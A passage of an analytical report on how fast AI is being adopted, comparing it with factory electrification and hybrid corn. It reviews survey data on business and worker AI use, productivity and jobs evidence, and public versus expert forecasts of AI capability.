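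Owners waited because scrapping a factory that still worked did not pay, David argues in a passage quoted in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. An owner with a sound building full of shafts could gain a little by changing the engine, but he had to write off the building to gain a lot.

Electricity supplied just over 50% of manufacturing power in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. If the ceiling was 100%, *r* was roughly 0.14 per year, and going from 10% to 90% took about 32 years, compared with 4.4 years for corn at a slope of 1.00. Corn probably spread faster because farmers chose their seed every spring, whereas factories lasted for decades.

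David and Wright also credit cheaper power from regional utilities and the good investment climate of the 1920s. They give equal attention to labour. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, so firms had new reasons to use workers well. Redesign might have come sooner if these conditions had, so this history does not prove that redesign takes forty years.

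### The Solow paradox and the productivity J-curve

David was trying to explain what became known as the Solow paradox. In the *New York Times Book Review* in July 1987, the economist Robert Solow had remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David argued that offices full of computers were like factories that had only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor.

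In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson added a second explanation, based on measurement. To get much from a new technology, firms have to retrain staff, reorganise work and build up data and software. Much of this work is investment. Statisticians count the hours people spend on it, but national accounts largely miss what it creates because firms don't sell it.

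Suppose 100 workers at a firm make 100 units a year. The firm moves ten of them to redesigning the work, and output drops to 90. Measured productivity falls by 10%, although the firm may have created a new way of working that is worth the missing ten units. Two years later, all 100 workers are back in production and make 125 units. Measured productivity has risen by 39% from its low point, but this overstates the improvement because some of the extra output is a return on an investment nobody recorded. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs past its old level, roughly like a J.

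David's account and the J-curve both predict weak productivity figures in the early years. In David's account most of the redesign has not begun by then, while in the J-curve it is well under way but does not appear in the statistics. A disappointing technology would also produce weak figures, so they cannot show that a J-curve is in progress. Showing that requires direct evidence of the hidden investment, such as staff time spent on retraining and reorganisation.

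### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University apply this history to AI in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI could matter as much as electricity or the internet but expect its transformative effects to take decades.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a detailed commentary on the essay, describes the four stages Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to pass through. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people adopt the products, and finally organisations, laws and habits change to suit them. Each stage has its own sources of delay. A model that can do a task may not do it reliably enough to sell. A product that does well in testing may fail in use, as Epic's sepsis prediction tool did when it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Organisations then have to change how they work, which Narayanan compares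 to factory electrification in *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation based on the essay.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that delays at the later stages hold back the earlier ones. Much of the knowledge AI would need is tacit or secret, so developers can acquire it only by deploying systems. Their main example, the self-driving car, has taken more than two decades because each improvement depended on experience on real roads.

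In an August 2024 survey, 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but it was used for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. These numbers are too old to describe AI use now, but they show the gap between how many people adopt a technology and how much they use it.

In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend that people keep AI under close supervision and that regulation help them do so. Their timetable therefore depends partly on firms and governments choosing to be careful.

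### Objections to the decades forecast

A company can release a new AI model to a billion people overnight, without first building infrastructure in each town as electrification required. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens therefore rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with personal computers and prefers social media, search and smartphones, which spread within years. She adds that surveys of adults leave out companies' use through programming interfaces, where the heaviest use may be. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that people who can get a product instantly still need time to change their habits and workflows. In terms of the logistic curve, instant release brings the starting date forward but does little to increase the growth rate, *r*.

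A stronger objection is that AI can do part of its own integration. An AI agent can read a company's manuals and write the code that connects it to the company's systems, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. Second Thoughts suggests that AI might adapt itself to the job instead of requiring people to restructure the job, as earlier technologies did. That would raise *r*. It would also weaken David's explanation for delay, because firms would have less to scrap.

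Output at the software firm that He and colleagues studied nearly doubled in ten months, far faster than any factory electrified, but the load on the people who approved the code nearly doubled too. In a hospital, the people who approve work are responsible for patients' safety and bear legal liability, and an agent that writes good software cannot take over either responsibility.

Competition could also shorten the wait. Second Thoughts mentions start-ups and lightly regulated countries that might adopt AI quickly and then outcompete everyone else. A new firm has no old investments to write off, so it can organise itself around AI from the start. Newcomers will find this easier in advertising than in air traffic control, where they need permission to operate.

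The last objection is that AI may speed up AI research. Second Thoughts contrasts self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that surpassed every human chess player after three hours of playing against itself. AI research falls between the two. Programs can write code and run experiments inside a data centre without waiting for customers, but choosing worthwhile experiments is harder to practise. METR's estimate that capabilities were recently growing about twice as fast as before is hard to reconcile with the idea that each advance depends on the previous one being widely used.

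On this point Narayanan and Kapoor look too pessimistic about capability, but they could still be right about use. An organisation that takes two years to adopt a new capability is as far behind the frontier as a person whose beliefs are two years out of date. Measured by METR's time horizons, that gap is a factor of more than ten. Faster research widens the gap between what AI can do and what most people do with it, unless the better models are also much easier to adopt.

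oliviahelens makes a separate point about the word "normal". Even if AI spreads slowly, she argues, that is a fact about institutions, and the eventual change could still be larger than any before it. Electricity is a good guide to speed only if AI resembles it in the respects that caused the delay.

### Which regularities carry over to AI

Griliches's finding about profit should apply well to AI. Organisations will adopt AI soonest where they gain most from it and where somebody has built a suitable product, so the speed of adoption will vary greatly between fields. An economy-wide average will hide that variation, just as a national average for hybrid corn would have hidden the gap between Iowa and Alabama.

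David's finding that large gains depend on reorganisation also seems likely to hold for AI. It fits Demirer and colleagues' results on software, where developers wrote far more code but the number of finished releases rose much less. The cross-country evidence also shows that wide access can coexist with shallow use for a long time.

The length of past lags is a poor guide to how long AI adoption will take. Factories took decades to electrify largely because buildings and machines wear out slowly, and most office work has no equivalent of the factory's overhead shaft. A well-funded software team could plausibly adopt AI in months, but adoption could still take decades where the obstacle is law, safety or expensive equipment. Extrapolating from the way past lags have shortened doesn't help either, because that trend is about how soon a technology arrives, not how long widespread use takes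 to follow.

The logistic curve may fit AI badly because it assumes that people adopt roughly the same thing throughout. Hybrid corn kept about the same percentage advantage over ordinary corn from one area to another, and a constant ceiling fitted Griliches's data for most areas. AI models change substantially within a year. Each improvement can raise the ceiling by making AI worthwhile for new kinds of work, and can raise *r* by increasing the gains. It can also give firms a reason to wait for the next version, or force them to redo a reorganisation they have just finished. A firm that arranged its work around autocomplete in 2024 had to rearrange it for agents within about two years, whereas factory owners in the 1920s did not have to replace unit drive so soon after installing it.

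## Measuring how far AI is used and what it has changed

Estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2026 range from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten, mostly because the surveys differ in their questions and respondents. Counts of firms or users measure diffusion, but they are a poor guide to adoption intensity, which has to be measured with data on hours, spending or how much of a task people hand over to AI.

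### Firms that use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau sends a survey to about 200,000 businesses, asking whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tracks the results and puts the share at 24.6% for late September and early October 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census results with much higher figures from the consultancy McKinsey and from Ramp, which has data on what businesses pay for. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia and reports a figure between the Census results and those higher figures.

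| Source | Share using AI | Who is in the sample | What counts as use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, autumn 2026 | 24.6% | US employers of all sizes, few of them large | Any business function in the past two weeks |
| Ramp, September 2026 | 55.9% | US businesses in Ramp's payments data | Any payment for an AI product that month |
| Yotzov and colleagues, November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% | Firms in four countries | Any current use |
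| McKinsey, May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% | 1,719 people in 97 countries, over a third of them at organisations with revenue above $1 billion | Regular use in at least one business function |

Firm size explains a lot of the spread. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, but they accounted for 32% of employment. A firm with 5,000 staff counts as a user even if only one department uses AI. Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, compares a business whose workers need AI to make what it sells with one that has only automated its customer service, both of which would report using AI.

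Changes in a survey's wording can look like changes in adoption. In September 2025, Apollo Global Management published a chart of Census data that seemed to show AI use at large firms falling from around 14% to 12%. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, redrew the chart a year later. The original question had covered only AI used in "producing goods or services". In November 2025 the Bureau extended it to any business function, and the figure for firms with at least 250 employees restarted at about 30%, then rose to 40.7% by October 2026. Much of the jump from 12% to 40.7% came from the new question, so comparing the two figures exaggerates the growth in adoption. People who remember the 2025 chart, meanwhile, may still think corporate adoption has peaked. On October 19, 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence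 or SI" instead of AI, so newer results may not be comparable either.

Under the survey wording used in 2025–26, growth in AI use has been steady and may have sped up recently. The share of firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December to early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and rose by about five points over the next five months. If every firm eventually adopts AI, the rise from 17.3% to 24.6% implies a logistic growth rate (*r*) of about 0.5 per year. Adoption would then take roughly nine years to go from 10% to 90%, about twice as long as hybrid corn took in the faster areas and less than a third as long as factory electrification. If only half of firms ever adopt AI, going from 10% to 90% of that ceiling would take a little over six years. Two readings are too few to determine the curve, but they make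 it hard to argue that business adoption has stalled.

### People, hours and delegation

The largest figures for AI use come from AI companies' counts of their users. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September, and Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, according to PPC Land. The two figures shouldn't be added together, because many people use both products. They shouldn't be ranked either, because a monthly count includes people who used the app only once that month.

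Surveys also miss AI use that people don't recognise. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* cites a late 2024 Gallup study in which about 99% of Americans used a product with AI features every week, but only 36% realised that those products used AI.

The best-known source on AI use at work is the Real-Time Population Survey, run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) reports that about 41% of the survey's respondents were using generative AI for work by November 2025. The Brookings survey of 1,163 adults in June 2025 found only 21%, but its sample included people without jobs. Among those with jobs, the share was 27–29%. It also found that 57% of adults used AI for personal purposes, mostly to search the internet.

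Hours of use are far lower than these shares might suggest. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. About 3,000 US employees surveyed alongside them averaged 1.8 hours, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), which is 4.5% of a 40-hour week. Breadth and intensity are connected by

share of all hours = share of people who use AI × share of those people's hours

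If 41% of workers accounted for all of the 4.5% of working time spent using AI, each would use it for an average of 11% of their hours, or about 4.4 hours a week. The 41% and 4.5% come from different surveys, so the 11% is only illustrative, but it shows how four in ten workers can use AI even though it is used in less than a twentieth of total working time.

Time spent using AI is becoming a worse measure of how much people rely on it as they delegate more. A worker who spends five minutes instructing an agent may get work that used to take an afternoon of typing back and forth, so reliance can rise while time spent falls.

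Anthropic's Economic Index, which classifies how people use its Claude models, is one of the few sources on delegation. In its January report, Anthropic (2026) found that people worked through a task with Claude in 52% of the chats it sampled from November 2025 and handed over the work in 45%. The share of chats in which users gave Claude an instruction and let it work with little back-and-forth had risen from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fallen to 32%. Businesses that build Claude into their own software mostly use it to automate work. Anthropic found more than 3,000 kinds of work task in the chats, but the ten most common made up 24% of chats.

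By spring 2026, how much people delegated to Claude varied with the product they used. In a later Economic Index report, Anthropic compared ordinary chats and its Cowork product with Claude Code, its tool for agents. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of messages in chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. On a five-point scale of how much autonomy Claude had, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher, and about two-thirds of that difference came from people delegating more of the same kinds of task. These data cover only Claude's users, and Anthropic uses Claude to classify the conversations.

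Spending is another measure of how intensively AI is used. At the software firm that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer. Pull requests per developer rose by about 1.7 times over the same months.

Gaps in Claude use are narrowing between US states but not between countries. Differences between states in use per person shrank by nearly a quarter in the three months to November 2025, and at that pace would mostly disappear in two to five years. The January report estimates that this is about ten times as fast as major technologies spread across the country in the 20th century, though three months is a short period to extrapolate from. Use still tracks countries' incomes closely, and poorer countries showed no sign of catching up.

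### Why much more code produces a little more software

Use changes output only as fast as the rest of a job allows, as Demirer and colleagues found when they compared code with releases. Their results for each kind of tool, 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted it, show where the gain shrinks:

| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +10% |
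| Agents that work alongside the developer | +741% | +109% | +20% |
| Agents that work alone | +658% | +34% | Not measured |

The rows add up to the study's headline figures of about 180% more commits and 30% more releases. The releases figure leaves out any contribution from agents that work alone, since they can't publish a release themselves, and developers who had published nothing in the weeks before they adopted the tools. Newcomers may partly explain why the number of new iPhone apps rose by much more than 30%, from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026.

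Some of the gain may not be due to AI. Developers often pick up new tools when they are busy, and those who adopted Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, then made 23% more commits. Subtracting all of that increase would still leave a large effect of AI on commits.

A simple formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, shows how a big gain in one step becomes a small gain overall. If a share *s* of a process gets *k* times faster and the rest doesn't change,

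speedup = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Suppose releasing software used to take one unit of time, and coding, which took a share *s* of that time, became *k* times as fast. The unchanged part still takes 1 − *s*, and coding now takes *s*/*k*. A 180% rise in commits means coding is 2.8 times as fast, and 30% more releases means the whole process is 1.3 times as fast. Solving for *s* gives about 0.36, so the results are consistent with coding having been about 36% of the work of releasing software.

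The 36% is an illustration and shouldn't be quoted as an estimate. If *k* is based on lines of code, which rose about 17-fold, the share comes out at 24%. Leaving the agents that work alone out of the commits, as the study does for releases, gives 39%. The formula also assumes that every release needs the same mix of work. Still, it is useful for seeing what further progress would do:

| Speed of coding | Speed of everything else | Gain in releases |
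|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times | Unchanged | 30% |
| 5.6 times | Unchanged | 42% |
| Instant | Unchanged | 56% |
| 2.8 times | 1.5 times | 80% |

Doubling coding speed again adds only 12 points to output, while a 50% improvement in reviewing, testing and launching adds 50 points. A modest advance outside coding could therefore make output jump.

Demirer and colleagues' own model is more flexible and leads to the same conclusion. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, where zero would mean the two must be combined in fixed proportions. They also find that the bottleneck is moving. Autocomplete helped only with writing code, whereas agents raised the number of pull requests by far more than their effect on code alone would predict. If AI takes over more of the later stages, the gap between commits and releases should narrow.

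### Frictions inside organisations

Code review is the best-documented bottleneck. At the firm in He and colleagues' study, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. The firm coped mostly by automating review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human review also became thinner, as the share of pull requests with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The rate at which developers later reversed changes did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but the reversal rate doesn't capture security holes or code that is hard to maintain.

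Other teams seem to be doing the same. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, and only 1% had no experience of AI review. The interviews suggest that developers turned to AI because they had more code to review. So if an organisation decides to check less, checking can stop slowing work down even though nobody has become better at it.

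Developers also gain less from AI when they work on older systems. At one firm, adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Age itself may not be the cause, because the newer code also used more modern technology. Many large organisations depend on software much older than this firm's, which dates from 2012, so their gains could be smaller still.

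It is less clear how much skill matters. He and colleagues found that developers' output was about 1.5 times its pre-adoption level three months after they adopted AI and twice its pre-adoption level after nine months, and the gain grew with how much they had used the tools. That looks like learning, but the researchers could not separate the effects of new models from everything else that changed in the same months. Demirer and colleagues saw a similar rise among early users of Claude Code but attribute it mainly to better models, because the effect jumped when Claude Opus 4.5 came out. They add that developers who adopted autocomplete in 2022, when the model behind it stayed the same, did not improve over time. This comparison is helpful but not decisive, because accepting autocomplete suggestions takes less skill than directing an agent.

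The answer affects forecasts because late adopters will need most of a year to catch up if the gains come from learning, but can start nearly level with experienced users if they come from better models. Poor skills also create work for others. Scientific American reports that engineers have had to help colleagues with incomplete software built with AI, and that low-quality AI submissions have taken up core developers' time on some open-source projects.

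Liability should slow AI most in fields such as medicine, but the evidence for this is indirect. In the Census data, health care and social assistance businesses report slightly more AI use than average, 27.6% against 24.6%. However, the most common application among health workers in the Brookings survey was communicating with patients, and a study that Brookings cites found that hospitals in 2022 used AI mainly to predict demand and automate scheduling. Liability may be keeping AI away from clinical decisions, since a scheduling error carries less legal risk than a missed diagnosis, but the same pattern would appear if the tools were better at paperwork than at medicine.

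Firms get round the other obstacles by reorganising, which takes time, as it did when factories electrified. The firm that He and colleagues studied ordered a doubling of output. Over the next ten months, it rebuilt its review process around AI reviewers and automatic approval, and managers who had written little code began contributing more.

### What executives report

In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues between November 2025 and January 2026, 89% of executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the previous three years. More than 90% said it had not affected employment. The average productivity gain was 0.29%.

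Light use explains much of this. Suppose an employee uses AI for 1.8 hours a week and it halves the time her tasks take. She gains 1.8 hours, or 4.5% of a 40-hour week. If AI saves a quarter of the time instead, she gains 0.6 hours, or 1.5%. Sales per employee would rise by less if she spent some of the saved time checking the AI's work, or if the firm had no extra customers to serve. Sales also change for many other reasons, so an executive could easily miss a change of 1%.

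Most of the three-year window came before agents that could complete long tasks, and the survey ended before the models of 2026 appeared. The 89% figure reflects the effects of earlier tools under shallow use and provides almost no evidence of what current models can do.

Another survey, of nearly 750 US executives, found larger gains. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* reports positive effects at their firms, especially in finance and high-skill services. The average gain was 1.8% for 2025, with 3.0% expected for 2026, according to the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*. Different samples could explain some of the gap between the surveys. The US survey drew some of its respondents from professional networks and Duke University alumni, and it asked about gains from investing in AI. The average can also hide many firms that gained nothing. It would be 1.8% if one firm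 in ten gained 18% and the rest gained nothing.

The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which is less than half a percentage point a year, and to cut employment by 0.7%. But they were forecasting early in a period of rapid improvement and had just seen almost no effect, so they may not have been well placed to anticipate a large one.

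### Jobs

Few firms say that AI has changed how many people they employ. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) compares two rounds of a Census question about the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% of firms said AI had increased their employment and 2.6% said it had reduced it. Two years later, with many more firms using AI, the figures were 2.3% and 2.0%. These are shares of firms, so a few big employers could have made large cuts without changing them much.

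The wider US labour market at the end of 2026 is weak in places but has not collapsed. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, while payrolls shrank by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month, which is very few for an economy as large as the US. Some of those companies may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

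Layoff counts may miss much of AI's effect on jobs. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected about two-thirds of AI's job reductions to come from hiring fewer people. A November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs*, found that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicts. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes from people firms never hired, and the report names AI as a possible cause.

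AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the decline began when only a few per cent of firms told the Census Bureau they used AI, and nearly two years before Claude Code came out. AI is a more plausible cause of weak hiring in 2025 and 2026, especially in software. To separate AI's effect from that of a slow economy, researchers would have to show that hiring fell most in the jobs where people delegate most to AI, and that it fell after the tools could do the work.

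## Finding out what people think AI can do

An executive who reports that AI has not changed her firm's productivity may still think the models are very capable. To find out, researchers have to ask her about capability, and her answer may depend on whether they ask about today or 2030. AI surveys contain four kinds of question that are easy to confuse, and each needs a different check.

| Kind of question | Example | How to check the answer |
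|---|---|---|
| Present capability | Can AI do this task as well as a skilled professional today? | Test results from the same month |
| Future capability | Will AI be able to do it by 2030? | What AI can do by 2030 |
| Personal experience | How much time does AI save you? | Records or trials of that person's work |
| Likely adoption | What share of working hours will involve AI in 2030? | Later measurements of use |

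Only questions about what AI can do now can measure a perception lag directly. When groups make different forecasts for 2030, nobody can tell which group is right until 2030 arrives or AI does the task early. Answers about personal experience depend on people's jobs and tools as well as on the models.

### What people think AI can do today

The best evidence against a large lag comes from a study by Sacher and colleagues, which Anthropic published in October 2026. In August they put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic staff. One set of questions covered eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each task as well as a skilled professional, whether or not companies would use it. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the study, reports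 that the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. If the public were far behind, the staff, who work with frontier models every day, should have rated AI as much more capable.

Still, the two groups could agree and both be wrong. A short list of tasks is also too coarse to detect some lags. For example, two people could both answer that AI programs as well as a professional, while one is thinking of a half-hour bug fix and the other of a week of engineering. If time horizons double every four months, their beliefs would be about two years apart on METR's scale.

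The first Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026) surveyed a larger sample of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over. YouGov ran the survey online in November and December 2025. Respondents rated how well AI could do each of 14 workplace tasks "today". The share who thought AI was at least as good as humans ranged from 44% for service and support to 75% for research.

If the public badly underrated AI, people would not give answers like these. Respondents may even have overrated it, since much newer models still fell short of Epoch's employee standard a year later, including on research. But Epoch's tasks involve planning and interpreting original studies, while many respondents may have taken "research" to mean looking things up. Unless a survey defines the task, it is hard to tell whether someone who rates AI above humans is overrating it or correctly judging it on an easier task.

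Measuring how long public belief takes to catch up with AI capability requires more than one survey. Anthropic plans to repeat the Public Record regularly. If each round asks about the same tasks and someone also tests models on them, researchers could compare the date when AI passes a test of a task with the date when half the public believes AI can do it.

People can think AI is good at a task and still not want it involved. Even on research and data analysis, where respondents rated AI most capable, nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work. Low use is therefore poor evidence that people underrate AI, although respondents were more willing to accept it on tasks they thought it did well.

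Many people have also noticed that progress is fast. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll from March, a slight majority of adults said AI was developing faster than they had expected. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Lovely's claim that progress has become invisible. But a model that is already a year old can still surprise someone, so the poll doesn't show that people are up to date on what AI can do.

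### What people expect by 2030

The public and Anthropic's staff disagree much more about the future. Sacher and colleagues report that 39% of the public and 91% of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. When asked about their own jobs, US workers expected on average that AI would be able to do the work that takes up 28% of their hours by 2030, while staff expected 75%. Over half of staff, but 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work.

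The public's percentages leave out people who answered "don't know", who made up 12–21% of respondents depending on the question. Staff did not have that option, though they could skip questions. If 21% of adults had no view on the Nobel-level question, the 39% would be only about 31% of everyone asked, or 52% if all the undecided people had expected such a discovery. Both figures are far below the staff's 91%, so the exclusion can't explain the gap. It does make the results harder to compare with the Public Record, which keeps undecided people in its totals and so reports lower percentages.

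Morning Consult surveyed the public through an opt-in online panel and weighted the answers by age, sex, race, education, region and income. But people who join online panels may know more about AI than other people with the same demographics, and the panel leaves out adults who don't use the internet. For both reasons, the true gap between the public and the staff may be somewhat wider than the survey shows.

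The staff are an even less typical group. Anthropic polled its own employees and did not weight the answers. Many employees presumably joined because they already expected rapid progress, and they stand to gain financially if it happens. Their forecasts deserve attention because they have unusually good information about where the models are heading, but the 52-point gap does not measure how far the public is from the truth.

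The difference between 28% and 75% of working hours is harder to interpret, because the two groups do different work. A roofer and a software engineer who agree about what AI will be able to do could truthfully answer 10% and 75%. To isolate differences in belief, a survey would have to ask both groups about the same job, or compare the staff with people in similar occupations elsewhere. The Nobel-level question avoids this problem because everyone is judging the same achievement.

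Public expectations may be rising quickly. Morning Consult asked another 7,613 adults the same questions between September 17 and 24, and 44% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up five points in about a month. With samples this large, chance alone probably didn't cause the change, but a different mix of volunteers might have. It was also the largest change on any question, so it probably exaggerates how much opinion moved overall.

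### What people say AI does for them

Sacher and colleagues found that 26% of US adults who use AI at work said a task takes them a quarter of the time or less with AI, which means working at least four times as fast. Among Anthropic staff, the figure was 59%. Neither group's claim is backed by a measurement, and self-reports like these can be wrong by a lot, as METR's 2025 trial showed.

But it makes sense that staff save more time. They have the newest tools, and many write software, where AI is strongest. They also delegate to AI on a scale that few other workers do. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents inside Anthropic were working six times as many hours as its employees.

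Sacher and colleagues also used an economic model to estimate the growth implied by each person's answers about capability, adoption, autonomy, time savings and how easily displaced workers find new jobs. The median US adult's answers implied economic growth of 5.4% in 2030, and the median staff member's implied 17.1%. At those rates, the economy would double in about 13 years and four and a half years, respectively. Park reports from the study's appendix that beliefs about time savings contributed more to the difference than any other factor.

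Even the lower figure is about twice the normal growth rate of the US economy, so the public's answers do not imply that AI will be a minor technology. But respondents did not forecast growth themselves, and many might reject the model's figure.

In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the relationship is about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues suggest that the groups have similar theories of the labour market but different experiences of AI. This is plausible, but people who already expected a lot from AI may also have been more likely to join Anthropic. Surveying new employees when they start and again a year later would help separate the two explanations.

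Outside work, AI use is common, but most people don't see it as a big change. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of US adults said in May that they had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the past week. Only 18% said AI already heavily influenced their daily routine. Another 45% expected it to within five years, and 16% thought AI would never affect them significantly.

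If the 18% measured what people think AI can do, it would suggest that the public is far behind, but the 75% from the Public Record suggests otherwise. Both figures could be accurate, since a retired teacher, for example, may know that AI can summarise medical studies well but have little reason to ask it to.

### Forecasts by experts and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute compares the public's views with those of a broader range of specialists than one company's staff. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI experts, the public and "superforecasters" (people who did very well in earlier forecasting tournaments) over three years.

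Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses 68 LEAP forecasts to compare experts' expectations with the public's. On questions about capability, the two groups agreed only 9% of the time. When they disagreed, the public expected slower progress in 71% of cases. The public therefore expected slower progress than the experts on about 65% of all capability questions and faster progress on about 26%.

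LEAP's public group may understate the gap. Although reweighted to match the US population, it consists largely of people who were unusually engaged in earlier research and have probably thought about forecasting more than most people.

On some questions, experts and the public give similar forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median forecasts for the capacity of the world's largest data centres at the end of 2030 were 92 gigawatts from experts, 86 from superforecasters and 83 from the public. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed AI researchers and the public in May 2024 and found no significant difference between the two groups' median forecasts of when AI will have subjective experience, meaning the ability to perceive or feel.

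LEAP asked panellists to predict how their fellow panellists would describe AI progress in 2030, as the blogger titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Aigazine reports the result as experts putting "23% odds" on rapid progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outperforms people at software engineering. But a panellist could be certain that progress will fall on the border between moderate and rapid, and answer that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. She would be predicting how the panel will disagree about labels, which doesn't mean she gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after the criticism, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

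### The Millennium Prize problems

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematics problems chosen in 2000, each with a million-dollar prize. The public gave a higher probability than experts did that AI would solve one by 2030. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven.

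So the public was closer on this question, though it may not have understood AI better. Stanford HAI also reports that the public's forecast of AI's accuracy on the maths benchmark FrontierMath in 2030 was 25 points below the experts'. It is hard to think of a good reason to expect AI to be worse at hard maths problems than the experts do, but more likely to solve one of the hardest.

A more mundane explanation is that people who are unsure of a probability often pick a number near the middle of the scale. That raises the public's answer on any event that experts consider unlikely. Researchers could check this by counting how many people answered exactly 50% and seeing whether the same people also gave high probabilities to other unlikely events. One success is also weak evidence of who forecasts better, because a forecaster who gives something a 60% chance has not predicted that it won't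 happen.

The FrontierMath forecast is a clearer case of the public underestimating the pace of AI progress. If the public's median forecast for 2030 was 25 points below the experts', it was at most 75%, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier in 2026.

The proof is also relevant to the Nobel-level question. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but proving the Riemann hypothesis is at least as hard as much of the work that wins one. On a generous reading, AI had reached a level by November 2026 that most of the public, when asked in August, did not expect it to reach by 2030. On a strict reading, the question is about scientific discovery, and the proof doesn't count because AI can search for a proof without a laboratory or a clinical trial.

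### How far the experts were off

Experts are an imperfect standard because they have underestimated progress too. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported forecasts of when a model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by METR. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

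METR's November results suggest that AI has either reached this milestone or will do so soon. They put the 50% time horizon of the best models at about a working week, or 40 hours. In METR's formula, setting the success rate to 80% makes the left-hand side ln(0.8/0.2), which is about 1.39. Rearranging gives

80% horizon = 50% horizon / 2^(1.39/*β*)

where *β* is the steepness of METR's curve. With a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 80% horizon is eight hours if *β* is 0.6, and longer if *β* is higher. If *β* is only 0.45, the 80% horizon is a little under five hours, and one more doubling would take it past eight. At the recent pace that takes 3.6 months, so the milestone would arrive by spring 2027. Naam's projection of 26.7 hours would mean that AI is already well past the milestone.

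| Group | Median forecast | Roughly how late, if AI gets there by spring 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 1 year |
| Experts | 2030 | 3 years |
| Public | 2037 | 10 years |

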